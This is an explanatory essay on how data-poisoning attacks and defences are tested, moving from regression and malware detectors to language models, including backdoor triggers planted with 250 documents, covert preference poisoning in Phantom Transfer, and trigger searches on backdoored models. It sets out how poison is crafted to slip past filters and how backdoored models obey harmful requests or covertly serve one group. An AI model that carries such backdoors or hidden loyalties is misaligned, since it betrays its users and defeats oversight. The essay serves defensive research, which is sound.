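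When damage and detectability differ greatly in size, the larger one dominates. In an early version, lowering α from 1 to 0.6 abruptly turned the poison from extreme outliers into ordinary-looking points. Dividing each quantity by a reference value made the change gradual.

The attacker works on one batch of points at a time. He trains the model for 30 to 100 steps, traces back through those steps to find how moving each poisoned point would change the result, and moves the points accordingly. Each batch replaces about 7.5% of the genuine data, so six batches bring the poison to 45%. The researchers think an attacker could control this much data if it came from sensors or similar devices, because only a few suppliers make them and one vulnerability can expose many devices with little extra effort. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence.

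They attacked linear regression on four datasets: loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The datasets have 253 to 9,868 training points and 13 to 88 features. They also attacked small neural networks on the loan and heart disease data, and averaged every result over ten random splits of the data.

With no defence, the error rate rose with α, so stealthier attacks did less damage. At α = 1, some defences helped only while the poison stayed below about 15% of the data and did harm above that. At α = 0.1, most defences were worse than no defence. Huber regression did badly at every level of stealth on every dataset except the appliance data. Most defences also did poorly with neural networks, and on the loan data they did even worse than with linear regression.

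### How deleting outliers can help the attacker

A defence can do worse than nothing, as a small example shows. Suppose a regression model has no features, so it predicts the same number every time, and the best prediction is the average. The ten genuine values are the odd numbers from −9 to 9, which average 0. An attacker adds four values of 6, which raises the average to 24/14, or about 1.71. The defender knows that four values are poisoned and uses TRIM, which keeps the ten values closest to the current average, recalculates the average and repeats.

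The four values farthest from 1.71 are −9, −7, −5 and 9, all genuine. Without them, the average is 3.6. Now 9 is closer to the average than −3 is, so TRIM restores 9 and removes −3, which raises the average to 4.8. Another round changes nothing. TRIM has kept all four poisoned values and moved the average nearly three times as far as the poison did alone. It ends at 4.8 whichever ten values it starts with, even if their average is 0.

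An attacker who used four values of 20 would have moved the undefended average much further, but would have done worse against TRIM, which would have deleted all four within two rounds.

| Poison | Average with no defence | Average after TRIM | Defence gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four values of 20 | 5.71 | 0 | 50% |
| Four values of 6 | 1.71 | 4.8 | −56% |

Jagielski and colleagues, who designed TRIM, argued that any poison it kept would lie close to the genuine points and so do little harm. Each 6 in the example does lie close to genuine values and does little harm by itself, but most of the damage comes from TRIM deleting genuine values instead of the 6s.

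TRIM's theorem still holds here. With four poisoned values and ten genuine ones, it guarantees an average squared error of at most 55 on some set of six genuine values, compared with the clean model's 33 on all ten. The error is 12 on the six genuine values that TRIM keeps and 122 on the four it deletes, which the guarantee does not cover. The median, a traditional remedy for outliers, shares this weakness and moves to 4.

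Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the same problem in an artificial example with one feature. They gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, but it still began to fail when the poison exceeded about 24% of the data. They suggest that a large amount of poison can shift the model so far that the genuine points fit it worse than the poisoned ones do. They leave a fuller test of this explanation to future work.

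### BayesClean and its rivals

The researchers designed their defence, BayesClean, to avoid this problem. They compared it with TRIM, Sever, Proda and DUTI. Proda (2021) trains models on many small random groups of points to increase the chance that at least one group contains no poison. It then retrains each model on the points that fit it best and keeps the model with the lowest error. DUTI (2018) uses a small set of trusted examples and searches for the training points that most affect the error on those examples.

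BayesClean uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives every prediction a standard deviation as well as a value. It deletes the points whose recorded answers lie more than half a standard deviation from the prediction. Poison that conflicts with the genuine data increases the standard deviation, so BayesClean keeps a wider range of answers. The defender doesn't need trusted data or an estimate of the amount of poison.

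TRIM, Sever and Proda generally did well when there was little poison and worse when there was more. BayesClean was competitive against small amounts of aggressive poison, and it beat most of the others once the poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data, even when the attacker was trying to hide. DUTI also did well, except on the Boston house price data, where it had only eight trusted examples. With neural networks, BayesClean was competitive in most cases, but some gains were still negative.

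However, BayesClean deletes a lot of genuine data. If the genuine errors follow a bell curve, a band of half a standard deviation on either side of the mean contains only 38% of them. In the example with four values of 6, the standard deviation is about 5.6, so the band runs from −1.1 to 4.5. The defender would keep only −1, 1 and 3, whose average is 1. This result is better than with no defence, but the rule removes seven of the ten genuine values along with the poison.

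TRIM would keep the same three values if the defender set it to keep three and started it from the overall average. So in this example, the rule does better only because it deletes more values. This may also partly explain the study's results, because the researchers allowed TRIM to delete fewer points than BayesClean.

### Why researchers use old defences

Older defences are convenient baselines because they are often simple and many have public code, so other researchers can check the result. TRIM, for example, takes about a dozen lines to write down. But the same code can produce quite different tests in two papers if the settings differ.

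Attacks can be hard to compare across papers even when the papers use the same defence, as results with Huber regression show. In the 2018 tests that introduced TRIM, Huber regression more than tripled one poisoned model's error. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, from 2020, adding 2% poison to data on warfarin doses raised the median model's error by 30%, but the error of Huber regression by less than 1%. In 2026, Huber regression did badly on three datasets out of four. These papers used different attacks and different amounts of poison, so it is hard to tell from their results which attack was strongest.

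Some older defences come with proofs that limit how much harm an attack can do under certain conditions. If an attack does more harm than the proof allows, the data must violate one of those conditions. But the proof doesn't make the defence a serious obstacle on such data. Jagielski and colleagues tried a robust regression method with proven guarantees, but on their data its error was up to 63,087 times the undefended model's, and they left it out of their graphs.

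The best argument for testing a new attack against an old defence is that the defence sets a minimum the attack should beat. If a simple filter stops an attack, anyone who installs the filter is safe from that attack. That justifies including the filter in a test, but not leaving out stronger defences.

### Three complaints about the regression study

Critics can object that a baseline is old, that it does not match the attack, or that the researchers ran it badly, and each objection needs a different answer.

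A defence's age matters little by itself. Huber regression dates from 1964, and it almost completely withstood the 2020 attack on the warfarin data. A more serious objection to an old defence is that researchers have since improved on it. The 2020 paper also introduced iTrim, which runs TRIM with several guesses at the amount of poison. It picks the first guess beyond which the training error stops falling sharply, assuming that the poison is then gone. With 2% poison in the warfarin data, iTrim reduced the median error from 11.07 to 8.51, close to the clean value of 8.49.

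Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cite that paper for its attack, but they tested neither iTrim nor BIG-LID, a 2021 defence for regression that they describe. Their best reply would be that a newer defence may share TRIM's weakness. Removing well-hidden poison may not sharply reduce training error, so iTrim might delete hardly anything. That would avoid the harm that TRIM does but would not stop the attack.

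The defences match the attack in one important respect, because they are meant to stop attackers who want to raise a model's overall error. They are a worse match for the amount of poison. TRIM's own tests stopped at 20% poison. Its theorem applies to larger amounts, but its guarantee weakens as the amount grows. With 25% poison, the theorem covers at least two-thirds of the genuine data. With 45%, it covers only 18% and allows an error up to 5.5 times the clean loss. Sever's proof holds only up to about 3% poison.

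The researchers can answer that attackers don't have to stay within the range a defence was designed for. This is convincing for sensors that share a vulnerability, but less so for data from many separate contributors. The warfarin data, for example, came from 59 contributors, who each supplied only 1.7% of it on average.

The third complaint, that the researchers ran the defences badly, is the most damaging. They set every defence that needs a deletion quota to delete 40% of the data, whatever the amount of poison. They chose 40% because the poison could reach 45%, and called these strong defences. When only 7.5% of the data is poisoned, a filter with this quota must delete at least 35% of the genuine points, even if it ranks every point perfectly. When 45% is poisoned, it must leave some poison behind. TRIM does worse when the defender overestimates the poison, so the quota probably caused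 some of the negative gains. The researchers included runs with no poison, which could show how much harm the quota does by itself, but they do not discuss this.

Real defenders don't know the right quota either, so a test with a poor guess is still informative, but it needs a second test with a good guess. When the researchers gave TRIM the exact number in the artificial example, it still failed above 24% poison. The weakness is therefore real, but the main experiments don't show how large it is.

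Proda is a harder case because critics could blame either the researchers' settings or the method itself for its results. The researchers used groups of five points to save time, but their datasets have at least 13 features, and five points can't determine that many weights. Larger groups would take much longer because Proda would need many more of them. If 40% of the data is poisoned, it needs about 140 groups of five to reduce the risk that every group contains poison to the study's limit of 1 in 100,000. With groups of 14, the smallest that could determine a model for the Boston house prices, it needs about 14,700.

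### The same complaints about a malware attack

The complaints apply differently to the attack in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), which studgied how companies train models to recognise malicious software. Many companies take their labels from antivirus programs or from VirusTotal, a website that combines the verdicts of many such programs. Antivirus programs still rely heavily on short, telltale sequences of bytes, whereas a trained detector considers much more of the file.

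The attacker exploits this difference by changing a few bytes so that the antivirus verdict flips but the file still looks almost the same to the trained detector. He then submits many slightly different copies, hoping that dataset builders will collect them with their wrong labels. A detector trained on these copies learns the wrong answer for the original file. The attacker can thus get malware accepted or have someone else's harmless program blocked. He needs to see the antivirus verdicts but doesn't need to know anything about the detector.

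The researchers attacked eight detectors, with 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets. They added 100 altered copies of each target to the training data, so each target's copies made up about 0.06% of the data and all the poison together made up 3.7%. One test used labels from Microsoft Defender alone, while the other counted a file as harmless only if 13 antivirus programs all agreed. The detectors' performance on ordinary files hardly changed.

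The researchers then tried six defences. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the eight detectors. These averages are calculated from the paper's results for each detector and differ from its printed averages by up to two percentage points.

| Defence | Labels from 13 programs | Labels from Microsoft Defender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 98% |
| Spectral signatures | 87% | 94% |
| Sphere and slab filters | 85% | 92% |
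| Beatrix | 85% | 90% |
| Loss filter | 83% | 90% |
| SCAn | 85% | 94% |
| Partition voting | 87% | 90% |

The sphere and slab filters date from 2017, spectral signatures from 2018 and partition voting from 2020, but the age of these defences matters less than what they are designed to detect. Spectral signatures, SCAn and Beatrix are designed to detect traces of a backdoor, and this attack has no trigger. The sphere, slab and loss filters are designed to detect outliers, but the altered files resemble ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues give much the same explanation themselves. Xu and colleagues make the related point that targeted attacks in general leave no visible trace in the data as a whole, and they recommend finding and protecting the examples that are easiest to attack.

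Deep k-NN dates from 2019, but it would have been a better match because it checks for the conflict that the attack creates. It compares each example's label with its neighbours' labels, and malware labelled harmless should often have genuine malware around it. The defender would have to compare each file with more than 200 neighbours so that the 100 copies could not outvote the genuine files. The defence might still fail if the target resembled few other programs.

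An even more direct defence is to find near-identical files and limit how many enter the training set, since the attack depends on many copies of each target. Yang and colleagues recommend this but leave testing it to future work. Their results are good evidence that six published defences give little protection against this attack, but they don't show that the attack would still work against a simple check for duplicates.

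The filter settings look reasonable, since deleting 5% of each class is enough to remove all the poison if the two classes are about the same size. But the test of partition voting was almost meaningless because the researchers split the data into only five parts, with one model trained on each. With 100 copies of each target, each part gets about 20, so each model's training data contains roughly the same share of poison as the full dataset. Even if all five models agree, the guarantee covers at most two added files.

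Levine and Feizi used at least 50 parts in their tests. A guarantee against 100 added files needs at least 200 parts, which would leave about 800 of this dataset's files for each model. Detectors trained on so few files might be too inaccurate to use. Finding out would take another experiment, since the test with five parts doesn't measure this.

### What beating a defence can prove

Losing to an old defence is more informative than beating one. Suppose a defender can choose among several affordable defences, and let s(d) be the attack's success rate against defence d. The threat to this defender is

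S = the lowest value of s(d) among the available defences.

Testing an attack against one defence gives one value of s(d), which is an upper limit on S. If a filter cuts the attack's success rate to 5%, S is at most 5%, however old the filter is. If the attack succeeds 90% of the time against the filter, S could be anything from 0% to 90%. Testing against more defences can lower this limit but not raise it.

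In the malware tests with 13 antivirus programs, the best single defence was the loss filter, which left the attack with a success rate of 83%. But different defences worked best for different detectors. The loss filter reduced the success rate to 55% on one detector, and SCAn reduced it to 67% on another. If the owner of each detector had picked the best of the six defences, the average would have been 75%. That figure is optimistic for defenders, because the owners would need to know the results in advance. It still shows that an attack can look weaker when defenders have more choices, even though none of these defences closely matched the attack.

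An attack's failure is also evidence only about the conditions tested. The TRIM paper included a fast attack, called StatP, that places poison at the corners of the permitted range. It works well against linear regression. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, however, 10% of this poison raised a neural network's error only from 0.051 to 0.055, because the network could fit both the poison and the genuine data.

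The asymmetry is reversed for a new defence, because its value depends on the worst attack it might face. Failing against an old attack is therefore serious, and surviving one proves little. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a paper about backdoors in language models that is unrelated to the 2023 paper of almost the same name, points out that researchers have tested many defences only against poison selected at random or by simple rules, which can drastically underestimate the danger. Selecting the poison more carefully took about 76 hours of computing on graphics processors for one small benchmark, which a determined attacker could easily obtain.

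### Choosing the baselines

These arguments lead to a practical rule for anyone who tests a new attack:

1. **Match the threat model.** Choose defences built for the attacker's goal and for a similar amount of poison. A mismatched defence can show where its protection ends, but the paper should say that this is its purpose.
2. **Include the strongest current method.** Keep a simple older defence as a minimum, and judge the attack by whichever defence does best, not by the average. The same applies to new defences. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* presents a defence against several backdoors at once, which held the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 8%, compared with an average of 63% for other defences. The best of those other defences would be a more demanding comparison than their average.
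3. **Tune each defence as its designers would.** TRIM needs a sensible estimate of the amount of poison, and partition voting needs far more than five parts. If real defenders would lack the information to choose these settings, report a second result with default settings or a rough guess.
4. **Add an adaptive test.** Redesign the attack to get past the strongest defence, which shows how much the attacker gains by knowing it. Then let the defender respond to the attack, since in poisoning the defender often moves last. For the malware attack, the obvious response is to remove near-duplicates.
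5. **Claim no more than the tests show.** The regression study supports the claim that hidden poison can make TRIM, Sever and Huber regression worse than no defence, especially when the attacker controls a large share of the data. The malware study supports the claim that five filters, as its researchers ran them, give little protection against mislabelled copies. Neither study supports the broader claim that existing defences can't stop its attack.

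## How are defences tested when the model is a language model?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas a malware detector or an image classifier chooses from a short list of labels. An attacker can poison the data used in either pretraining or fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the public web. In fine-tuning, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using a much smaller set of questions and answers.

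Many older filters are poorly suited to the web text used to train language models. Spectral signatures and Deep k-NN, for example, rely on labels, which web pages lack. Distance from the average is also of little use in a collection that mixes recipes, court judgments and computer code. An attack's success is harder to define too, because the attacker may want a general change in behaviour, such as a bias in favour of one politician.

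### Filtering by gradients

A developer could in principle run Sever on a language model, because every training example still has a loss gradient. No one seems to have published a test of this. Sever takes little compute on a spam filter, but on a language model it would have to handle billions of numbers for each example and retrain the model after every round, which would take a great deal of compute.

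The closest relative with published results comes from Zhao, Xu and colleagues in *GradSentry* (2026). Their filter checks fine-tuning data before training begins. For each question and answer, it calculates the gradient for the model's last layer only, which turns internal features into a choice of next token, and keeps an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns. It then finds the 16 largest singular values of this matrix, which measure the gradient's strength in 16 separate directions, and divides each by their total to get the shares p₁ to p₁₆. The score is

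H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

H is close to 0 if the gradient lies almost entirely along one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. The filter sets a cut-off in the gap between the low and high scores and deletes the examples above it.

Sever looks for examples that pull in the same direction, whereas this filter scores each example separately, so it can detect poison even when most of the dataset is poisoned. In the tests, the filter found all the poison at every share from 1% to 90%. With 10% poison, Zhao and colleagues tried four backdoors on four sets of questions, using Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. The backdoors worked between 50% and 99.5% of the time before filtering and never worked afterwards. Judging by the reported scores, the filter also deleted about 8% to 10% of the genuine examples on one set of questions.

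These results may be partly due to the length of the poisoned answers. Every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click on a link, while genuine answers to trivia questions are often only a few words long. The last layer's gradient is a sum with one term for each token in the answer, and each term adds at most one direction, so a longer answer may score higher just because of its length. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that a poisoned example has to teach the trigger as well as the normal task. Testing a backdoor that replaces one short answer with another would help to separate the two explanations.

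Like the influence-based filter for summarisation data described earlier, this one has been tried only on fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues leave pretraining to future work. Wrongly deleted documents may be a bigger obstacle there than speed. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, one machine would take 23 to 58 days to filter 100 million documents of similar length, and large developers have many machines. But if the filter wrongly deleted 8% of the documents, the developer would lose eight million genuine ones, perhaps to remove a few hundred poisoned ones.

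### When 250 documents are enough

A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to attack a language model. This was the main finding of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models, including all the largest ones, received about 20 tokens of text per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The other half were smaller models that received half or twice as many tokens per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data at random. These documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

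Success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, which is a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably damaged text. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

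The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments. Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison's share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

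This is a problem for defences that state their protection in terms of ε, the poison's share of the training set. If the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the dataset grows, ε shrinks towards zero and the attack still works. Measured in tokens, ε was 0.0000016 for the largest models. If the conditions of Sever's theorem held for such a model, σ√ε would be about 0.0013σ. Such a small value wouldn't rule out the attack, because the theorem limits average loss on ordinary text, which doesn't contain the trigger.

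A small poisoned fraction ε also makes the poison harder to find. The guarantee for spectral signatures would then require the averages of the poisoned and genuine features to be about 1,900σ apart, compared with 24σ at 1% poison. A test with 1% poison also gives the attacker far more poisoned documents than needed, since 1% of 260 billion tokens is about 1.5 million documents of the length used in the study.

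Partition voting fits this attacker better, because its guarantee is expressed as a number of examples. To guarantee an answer against 250 added documents, a developer would need at least 500 models. Each would learn from about 520 million tokens, less than a twentieth of what the study's smallest models received at 20 tokens per weight. But the number of models needed doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so each model would get more data as the dataset grew. Even a few models might help, though without a guarantee. With five models, each would get about 50 of the 250 poisoned documents, and 100 weren't enough for the attack to work in these experiments. An attacker who expected this could write more documents.

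Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that developers normally do after pretraining. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, but still concludes that developers need defences that work at scale against a constant number of poisoned documents.

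### A defender who knows the attack

*Phantom Transfer*, first released in February 2026, tests whether filters can find poison in fine-tuning data that looks harmless. The attacker wants a model to favour a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. He generates the answers in his data with another model that already has this preference, then removes those that show it openly. Most of the remaining answers are short, sensible replies to ordinary questions. The researchers measured the attack's success by asking the trained model for its favourite religion, country and so on, in 50 different wordings. Models trained on clean data almost never named the attacker's subject.

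The main tests compare six treatments of the poisoned data, including random deletion as a control. Only the "oracle" defender knows the attack's method and target. Its AI judge, GPT-5.1-mini, received a full description of the attack and examples of telltale answers. Its word filter compared the data with a clean version of the same dataset. The table shows how often two OpenAI models named the attacker's subject, averaged over the paper's results for four subjects.

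| Defence | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | 57% | 60% |
| Unusual word frequencies, basic | 56% | 63% |
| Unusual word frequencies, oracle | 60% | 61% |
| AI judge, basic | 59% | 54% |
| AI judge, oracle | 52% | 50% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 39% | 33% |

The word filters and judges flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, so random deletion removed more poison than any of them. Paraphrasing did better, although the paper calls its effect marginal. On GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the attack's success rate by more than half for three of the four subjects, but the rate rose for the fourth.

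This test favours the defence, which answers the usual complaints about weak baselines. The oracle plays the same role as the 2017 filters that used the true class centres. A judge that fails when it knows the target is unlikely to succeed without that knowledge. Critics also can't easily blame careless settings, because the researchers first tried the defences on other attacks. In those trials, the oracle judges found every poisoned example in four datasets modelled on earlier work, with almost no false alarms.

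But a tool can be given information about an attack and still be unsuitable for finding it. The attacker had already screened his data with GPT-5.1-mini, so the same model was likely to find little when used as the judge, and a different judge might find more. The researchers also trained a small model on real samples of the poison, which gave it even more information than the judge had. It classified only about 30% of examples correctly, compared with 20% for guessing among the five classes. Even so, filtering with it reduced one of the four attacks to 0%.

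The researchers also ran spectral signatures and SPECTRE, which did about as well as random deletion. Both filters were poor matches for the attack because they look for an unusual minority among genuine examples. The main datasets contained only poison, so ε stayed at 100% whichever examples the filters deleted. The filters also used features from a separate text model, whereas the original methods look for traces of poison inside a network trained on it. Under the rule for choosing baselines, these results show the limits of two old defences and provide little evidence of the attack's strength. The researchers didn't include a gradient-based filter or formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poison.

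A developer can also question the model after training. When the researchers asked a model poisoned to favour Ronald Reagan about its preferences, a second AI system flagged a problem every time, but it also flagged an unpoisoned model 30% of the time. Questioning worked much less well when the bias appeared only after a trigger. The attack without a trigger therefore got past the data filters but not this simple check, although a 30% false-alarm rate is high.

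### Why the share of poison sometimes matters

For *Phantom Transfer*, the share of poisoned examples in the dataset mattered more than their number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000.

Readers who discussed the two results have suggested that adding clean documents does little to undo a backdoor because they almost never contain the rare trigger phrase, so the model learns nothing from them about how to respond to it. A general preference affects the model's ordinary answers, so in their view every clean answer helps counteract it. Another of the paper's results fits this explanation. Poisoned answers to narrow questions, such as sums, carried little of the bias by themselves, but the attack was stronger when they filled the rest of the dataset than when clean answers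 did.

The explanation can't be complete, since further clean training slowly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors. The two studies also used different behaviours, models and stages of training. A better test would give a model the same preference with and without a trigger, and vary the number and share of poisoned examples separately. If the explanation is right, a developer could weaken the untriggered preference by adding trusted data, but this would do little to weaken the triggered one.

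### Searching a model without its training data

A defender who can't see the training data has to examine the finished model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) released about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, for testing such methods. The defender has the weights and knows what behaviour to look for, such as obeying harmful requests, but doesn't know whether the model has a trigger or what it would be, and has no clean version of the model for comparison.

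In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that an attacker would probably hide the evidence, for example by deleting the poisoned data after training, and that an outside auditor might never have had access to the data. They assume that the defender knows the attacker's aim, since a model has countless harmless "triggers", such as a request to answer in Spanish, that also change its behaviour.

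The post reports that one method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while two others never did. The two that failed use the model's gradients to assemble a string of tokens that produces the unwanted behaviour. They found jailbreaks (strings that get past a model's refusals), but not the trigger. The successful method scans a list of candidate triggers. It combines each candidate's effect on refusal with how much the candidate weakens the link between the model's refusals and the weights that normally produce them.

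The comparison favours the scan if the trigger is already on the list, because the other methods have to build it from scratch. The full paper has a simpler version of the scan, which tries about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts and ranks them by how often they produce the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests, but Hughes and colleagues had added it to the list, which a real defender couldn't do. A list of single tokens would also miss most triggers made of several words. Ranking first can also mean very little, since in one model 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger.

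Some models also showed signs of tampering in their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. They scored from about 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than clean models that had otherwise received the same fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could watch for such changes. But defenders would need either a clean model for comparison, which the researchers' own threat model rules out, or some other way of knowing what score to expect.

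The researchers admit that their backdoors are unrealistic in many ways. They still consider simple backdoors a useful first test, because a defence that fails on them will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. Passing the test is weaker evidence of how a defence will perform on sophisticated backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that finds part of a trigger by reading the weights, without running the model. The method's inventors then designed attacks that stopped it from finding the trigger, while the backdoor worked as well as before.

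### Different defenders need different baselines

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that the developer should have the training data. Forethought is worried about secret loyalties, in which an AI system covertly serves one person or group. In its Plan A, the developer keeps a tamper-proof record of everything used in training, filters the data, tests the finished model and prevents anyone from swapping it for another. Plan B drops the record of the data, and Plan C also drops the protection against swapping. Forethought suspects that leading companies are currently at Plan C, though it calls the proposal a rough research note.

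The fair baseline depends on the plan. Under Plan A, a new attack should have to get past both data filters and tests of the finished model. An attack that has only beaten a filter has faced half of the defence, as the questioning in *Phantom Transfer* shows. The record would also make the tests more useful. An auditor who found a suspicious phrase could search the training data for it, and if the phrase were rare, 250 documents containing it would be easy to find.

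Data filters are not available under Plan B or to the auditor in *ToxScreen*, so evading them shouldn't count in an attack's favour. A fair test of the attack uses trigger searches, weight analysis and behavioural tests. A new search method should be compared with the simple token ranking on the same list of candidates. It shouldn't receive the poisoned data or a clean copy of the model unless the methods it is compared with do too.

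Forethought also suggests a procedure for testing defences. One team fixes its best defence, and a second team attacks it, gaining more power until it succeeds. The first team then improves the defence while the successful attack stays fixed. The first team gets extra help, such as more computing power or secrecy about how its filter works, only if it can't stop the attack without it. Such secrecy would have changed the test in *Phantom Transfer*, where the attacker could screen the poison with the same model that later judged it.
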